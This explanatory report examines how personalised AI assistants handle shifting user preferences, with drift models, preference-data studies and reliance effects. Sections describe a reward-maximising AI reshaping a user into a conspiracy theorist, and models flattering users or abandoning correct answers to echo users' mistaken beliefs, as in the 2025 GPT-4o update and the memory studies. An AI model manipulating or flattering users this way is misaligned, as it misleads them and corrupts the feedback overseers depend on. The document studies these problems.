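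In the study's pilot tests, people couldn't gain control with a fixed generic decoder or with one fitted to an expert user, so this task needs a personal model. But personal models also reveal whose they are. On the recordings, a classifier could never identify the user from the weights of a federated decoder but always could from those of a personal one, so an adapter fitted to one operator is itself personal data.

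Each participant also used a decoder with weights fitted to them in an earlier trial and then frozen. Its velocity error was 4.8 centimetres per second higher than that of the decoder that kept updating.

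## When the person's behaviour changes after the model has adapted

In the cursor study by Malcolm and colleagues, freezing a personal decoder made it less accurate. People may use an AI assistant for years, so the same problem would have far longer to develop. A model that adapts to someone once will keep suiting them only if the examples it adapted to resemble their later requests, their preferences stay the same, the model hasn't shaped those preferences, and they can still judge its answers.

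### One person in several settings

Someone may want two-line answers at work and long, patient ones at home when a relative is ill. If every calibration example comes from work, collecting more examples from work won't help at home.

The shrinkage model shows how much this matters. Let a person's preferred value of something, such as answer length, be θ + u, where θ is their usual preference and u is the departure from it in a particular setting. θ varies between people with variance τ², and u varies between one person's settings with variance ω². Suppose engineers average n signals from one setting, each with noise variance σ², and use the result in another. The expected squared error is

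σ²/n + 2ω²,

because the average includes the first setting's departure and misses the second's. Using the population mean instead gives an error of τ² + ω². The person's own average is therefore better only if σ²/n + ω² < τ². If one person varies between settings as much as people differ from each other (ω² = τ²), unlimited data from one setting does no better than knowing nothing about the person.

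Shrinkage recovers some of the benefit. With τ² = ω² = 1 and unlimited signals from one setting, the best estimate is halfway between the population mean and the person's average in that setting, which lowers the error from 2 to 1.5. Unlimited signals from each of four settings lower it to 1.2.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from language models. For each of 12 features of a response, such as its length or its use of lists, they estimated how strongly the feature raised a person's ratings. They then split the variation in that effect into a part that stayed the same across a person's conversations and a part that changed from one conversation to the next.

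The stable part was statistically significant for five of the 12 features after correction for multiple comparisons. It was largest for length, where the weight averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But for most features, the part that changed between conversations was at least as large. This is close to the case above in which data from one setting helps little.

Participants in PRISM had a median of six conversations each, which was too few to recover anyone's personal weights. Estimates of a person's weights from two random halves of their conversations had an average correlation of only 0.021. Adding personal information improved predictions of which response a person would rank higher by at most 0.13 percentage points, from 65.8%. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, added 1.11 points. PRISM's responses and sessions were short,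 so differences between people may be easier to detect in ordinary use.

*Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) seems to point the other way. In the study, people rated messages from a language model that researchers had given personality traits. Stable differences between people accounted for 54% to 82% of the variance in most ratings, though only 23% for perceived empathy. But these figures reflect differences in how high people's ratings are, and someone who gives every message 90 out of 100 has very stable ratings that don't help a model choose between messages.

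Some of the variation within a person has nothing to do with the setting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM participants who rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. It attributes 57% of the substantial differences in ratings to content that gave no basis for a stable view, such as a reply to "Hello". In another 32%, people seemed to be working out their view as they answered, for example on whether an AI should agree with a political statement. The sample had at most 136 repeated ratings.

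One remedy is to store what stays the same about a person separately from what changes with the setting. Wang and colleagues write a person's stable preferences as text and represent the conventions of each conversation topic as learned vectors. The vectors encode what people discuss in that topic, how they organise the conversation and what form the answers usually take. For a new topic, the method combines the vectors of similar topics. It transferred well between topics, but the test didn't cover changes in mood or workplace.

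Another remedy is to ask the person again in each setting, and the form of the question matters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, but participants' rankings of seven abstract qualities, such as creativity and factuality, didn't detectably predict that weight.

Many people accept being asked. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that participants rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74.2 out of 100 when it used their explicit judgements, and at 52.5 when it inferred their preferences from sources such as chat history. But when *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) studied systems that ask users how to build a page, it found that how much users welcomed the questions depended more on the person than on the task. After three sessions, the researchers could not identify any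 interface preferences stable and specific enough to reuse in other contexts.

A system can also mistake learning for a change of setting. Someone who asks for long explanations of tax rules in January and short ones in June may have learned the rules. A system that files the June requests under a "busy" setting would later go back to long explanations the person no longer needs.

### How much history to keep

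Suppose a preference moves at random, with variance q per interaction, and each signal of it has noise variance σ². A signal from i interactions ago describes a preference that has since moved by an amount with variance qi. If a model averages the last n signals to estimate the current preference, the expected squared error is about

σ²/n + qn/3.

The first term is noise, which more signals reduce. The second is drift, which grows with the length of the window. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, at

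n = σ√(3/q).

With σ² = 4 and q = 0.04, the best window is about 17 interactions.

| Signals averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| 17 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 4.01 |

Once the person's behaviour drifts, older history makes the estimate worse. Averaging 300 signals is then no more accurate than using the latest signal alone, which has an error of 4. Without drift, averaging the same 300 signals would give an error of 0.01.

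Engineers can also discount old signals gradually instead of dropping them. With these numbers, cutting the weight of every earlier signal by about 10% each time a new one arrives gives an error roughly 14% lower than the best window does.

The calculation depends on q, which nobody has measured well for AI assistants. *WASP* (2026) includes an indirect check using two collections of text by the same people over time, one of product reviews and one of abstracts. The researchers gave a language model part of a person's history and measured how well it predicted that person's later writing, using cross-entropy (lower is better).

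| History in the prompt | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Person's most recent part | 2.451 | 1.993 |
| Random earlier part | 2.474 | 2.041 |
| Person's oldest part | 2.497 | 2.054 |
| Another person's history | 2.539 | 2.058 |

In the first collection, the person's oldest history kept about half of the advantage that their most recent history had over a stranger's, but in the second it kept only 7%. History loses its value at very different rates, so one window length won't suit every use. The oldest part was still slightly better than a stranger's history. The test used one part at a time, so it doesn't show that adding old history does harm. A person's topics may also have changed while their preferences stayed the same.

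People also change their answers without any drift. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants compare the same pairs of responses again three days later, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. A person with a fixed preference whose choices match it 80% of the time would also make the same choice twice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Inconsistent answers are therefore weak evidence of drift unless the inconsistency grows with time.

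Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested for that growth. They asked 404 people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. When a comparison was repeated, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard.

The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). Drift was clearest among the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both least consistent. For them, a model trained on one session made more errors as the number of later questions grew, and the trend was significant for three of the four training sessions.

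Longer-term evidence suggests more stability. Kirk and colleagues returned to 530 PRISM participants after two years, during which the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. They showed participants the descriptions of desired AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed that their description still reflected their preferences, but 46.8% edited it when given the option. These descriptions are also general, so they are weak evidence of what people reward in a particular response.

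The same study tested a model that had learned a vector for each person from their 2023 ratings. Participants rated it 1.46 points higher on a 100-point scale than a model tuned on everyone's pooled ratings. The small gap could mean that people's preferences don't differ much or that they have changed since 2023. Testing vectors learned from new ratings would help distinguish the two.

### Detecting drift and discounting the past

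A system can compare recent signals with older ones and update when they differ, but this takes time when signals are noisy. If a preference suddenly moves by 1 and each signal has a standard deviation of 2, it takes 16 new signals for their expected average to be two standard errors from the old value. A lower threshold would let the system react sooner, but it would often react to noise.

*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this kind to build test users from social media activity. The rule treats an isolated contradiction as noise and a repeated pattern as a possible change. A lasting preference needs a support score of at least 20 if the evidence is explicit, such as likes, and 50 if it is implicit, such as lingering on a post. A short-term interest, such as one tied to a trip, needs only 3.

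These thresholds came from trial and error on one dataset with 30 days of activity per user. To protect privacy, each user in the dataset is artificial, drawn from the pooled records of about ten people with similar interests. Some apparent changes of mind may therefore be switches from one person's records to another's.

How the assistant manages its stored notes also affects how well it follows a change. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) compares two memory systems on one test user whose dietary preferences drift over 20 tasks. One regularly rewrites a summary of the user, and the other retrieves the stored notes most similar to the current request. The second doesn't distinguish outdated notes from current ones, because both may be equally similar to the request. The system that rewrites its summary earned 0.18 more total reward, but with one user this is only an illustration.

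Artificial users are a weak substitute for following real people. Kirk and colleagues had a language model play each participant, read that person's conversations with four models and rank them. It picked the person's favourite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 68.8% of the time.

Giving old data less weight helps a model adapt to people whose behaviour changes, but makes it worse for people whose behaviour stays the same. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) describes this problem in recommendation systems built on language models. Fine-tuning on recent data adapts the system to users whose interests have changed, but the system loses the preferences of users who were stable and inactive. Retraining on all the data serves both groups but takes much more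 computation.

Discounting also assumes that the latest preference is the right one. Many participants in the kidney study relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that tiredness could explain this, in which case the earlier answers are the better guide. But participants may also have worked out what matters to them, in which case a model should follow the later answers. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

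### When the model influences the preferences it learns

Both the window and the drift detector assume that preferences change independently of the model. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their framework, the person's cognitive state θ determines how they score each of the AI's actions, and an action can change θ as well as the outside world.

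In their example, Bob doesn't want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one anyway, he scores that action −100 but becomes a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further one +100. Leaving him alone scores 0. After T steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time has a total score of

−100 + 100(T − 1).

This is positive from the third step onwards, so a system that maximises Bob's scores as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist, although he objected at the start.

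Training on Bob's initial preferences avoids this only if he starts out opposed. If the engineers learn his preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him that way, even if he later begins to change his mind. Retraining may not help, because Bob may confirm that he wants more of the same. The same problem arises in performative prediction.

Following a person's initial preferences can also lead to an outcome they dislike. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would be unhappy as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he scores every step −10.

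Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide whose preferences count, including the person's current, initial and final ones. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids almost everything the system could do. The most cautious one allows influence only if every version of the person prefers the result to having no AI. Bob's two versions disagree, so the system isn't allowed to act.

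That result bears on the objection that some changes are welcome. A tutor or therapist is supposed to change how people think, and a student may rate hard exercises badly at first and value them later. The numbers in such a case could be identical to Bob's, so we can't use the mathematics to distinguish education from manipulation, and somebody has to judge whether the influence was legitimate.

### Agreement as a shortcut to approval

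A simpler form of the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users instead of giving accurate answers or good advice. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

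The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company believes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

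The update changed the model for everyone, but personal fine-tuning relies on the same kind of label. Kirk and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models, including the personalised one, scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10 than the models they hadn't fine-tuned. With response length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with participants rating a conversation 2.25 points higher out of 100.

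Stored memories can have a similar effect without any training. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked several models to judge personal dilemmas from an online forum, with and without the students' data, and measured how often the models failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Adding a memory profile of the student raised this rate by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT 5.1.

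In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested how memory affects a model's correct answers. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, then asked the model a related question that it could answer correctly without any history. The table gives the share of these correct answers that GPT-5.2 switched to the option supported by the user's mistaken belief.

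| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Zep memory | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| MemOS memory | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Mem0 memory | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The full conversation did much less harm than the memories made from it. Memory systems reduce a conversation to short notes, which can keep the user's mistake and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user admitted the mistake, Mem0's sycophancy rate on moral questions across the models tested fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Keeping the assistant's messages, or summarising the whole exchange, also reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at recalling facts.

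Removing memory altogether would also prevent some useful corrections. When the simulated user's belief was correct, memories led models to change wrong answers to right ones in 72–87% of moral questions and 38–43% of science questions. A narrower limit would let memory control form, such as length and layout, while the model answers factual and moral questions as it would for anyone. The PRISM ratings give some support for this, since differences between people were most stable for length. However, none of these experiments tested such a limit, and it would also block a user's accurate corrections.

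Neither memory study measured whether the users' own views changed. The studies show that a model's answers can move towards the person, but Bob's problem also requires the person to change in response. To test that, researchers would have to follow people who use a personalised assistant and compare them with people who use an ordinary one.

### Relying on the assistant

As people rely more on an assistant, their acceptance of an answer becomes a less reliable label of whether it is right. Suppose an assistant is wrong on 10% of tasks, and the user accepts every right answer but catches 80% of the wrong ones. The user accepts 92% of answers, and 2.2% of those are wrong. If the user starts checking less, or loses the skill to check, and catches only 30% of mistakes, the acceptance rate rises to 97% and the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises to 7.2%. The assistant hasn't improved,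 but the higher acceptance rate makes it look better suited to the user.

Controlled studies disagree about whether assistance weakens people's skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several experiments that randomly gave some people access to AI and later tested everyone without it. In one set of trials with 1,222 participants, the assisted group did better while it had help but scored 0.42 standard deviations lower than the unassisted group once the help was removed. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average assisted person at about the 34th percentile of the unassisted group. Shen and Tamkin found that professional programmers who learned a new software library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned without it, and did not finish significantly faster.

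Contractor and Reyes found the opposite in a supervised experiment with 211 people. Access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week.

How people used the assistant may explain the difference. In the trials with 1,222 people, the loss was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, people who asked for explanations gained most, and those who had the assistant write text lost their gains once they could no longer use the assistant. But participants chose how to use it, so weaker or less motivated people may have asked for solutions more often.

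The same problem affects a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Performance with the AI also overstated what people could do without it.

The best-known evidence from professional work comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an observational study of 19 experienced doctors. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found such growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. Critics noted that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that the number of growths found per procedure didn't fall significantly. An earlier randomised trial found no detection benefit from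 the same type of AI.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that a lower score shortly after brief assistance doesn't establish a lasting loss of skill, and that reports of thinking less hard don't show a loss of ability. None of these studies used an assistant fitted to one person. Personalisation could make the problem worse, because a model that learns that someone accepts complete solutions will offer more of them, and that kind of help was associated with losses. The model could equally learn to give hints to someone who says they want to learn.

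The proposed remedies are to offer hints before solutions and to have people do some tasks unaided. The evidence that hints protect skills comes mostly from comparisons between people who chose hints and people who didn't. Randomly assigning people to receive hints or solutions would give a better test.

Users would also endorse some loss of skill. A programmer may be glad to stop memorising a library's functions, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that a person and an AI together are often more capable than the person was before. The loss matters most when the person must sometimes work alone or catch the assistant's mistakes. Occasional unaided tasks would show users which skills they are losing, which their results with the assistant can hide.
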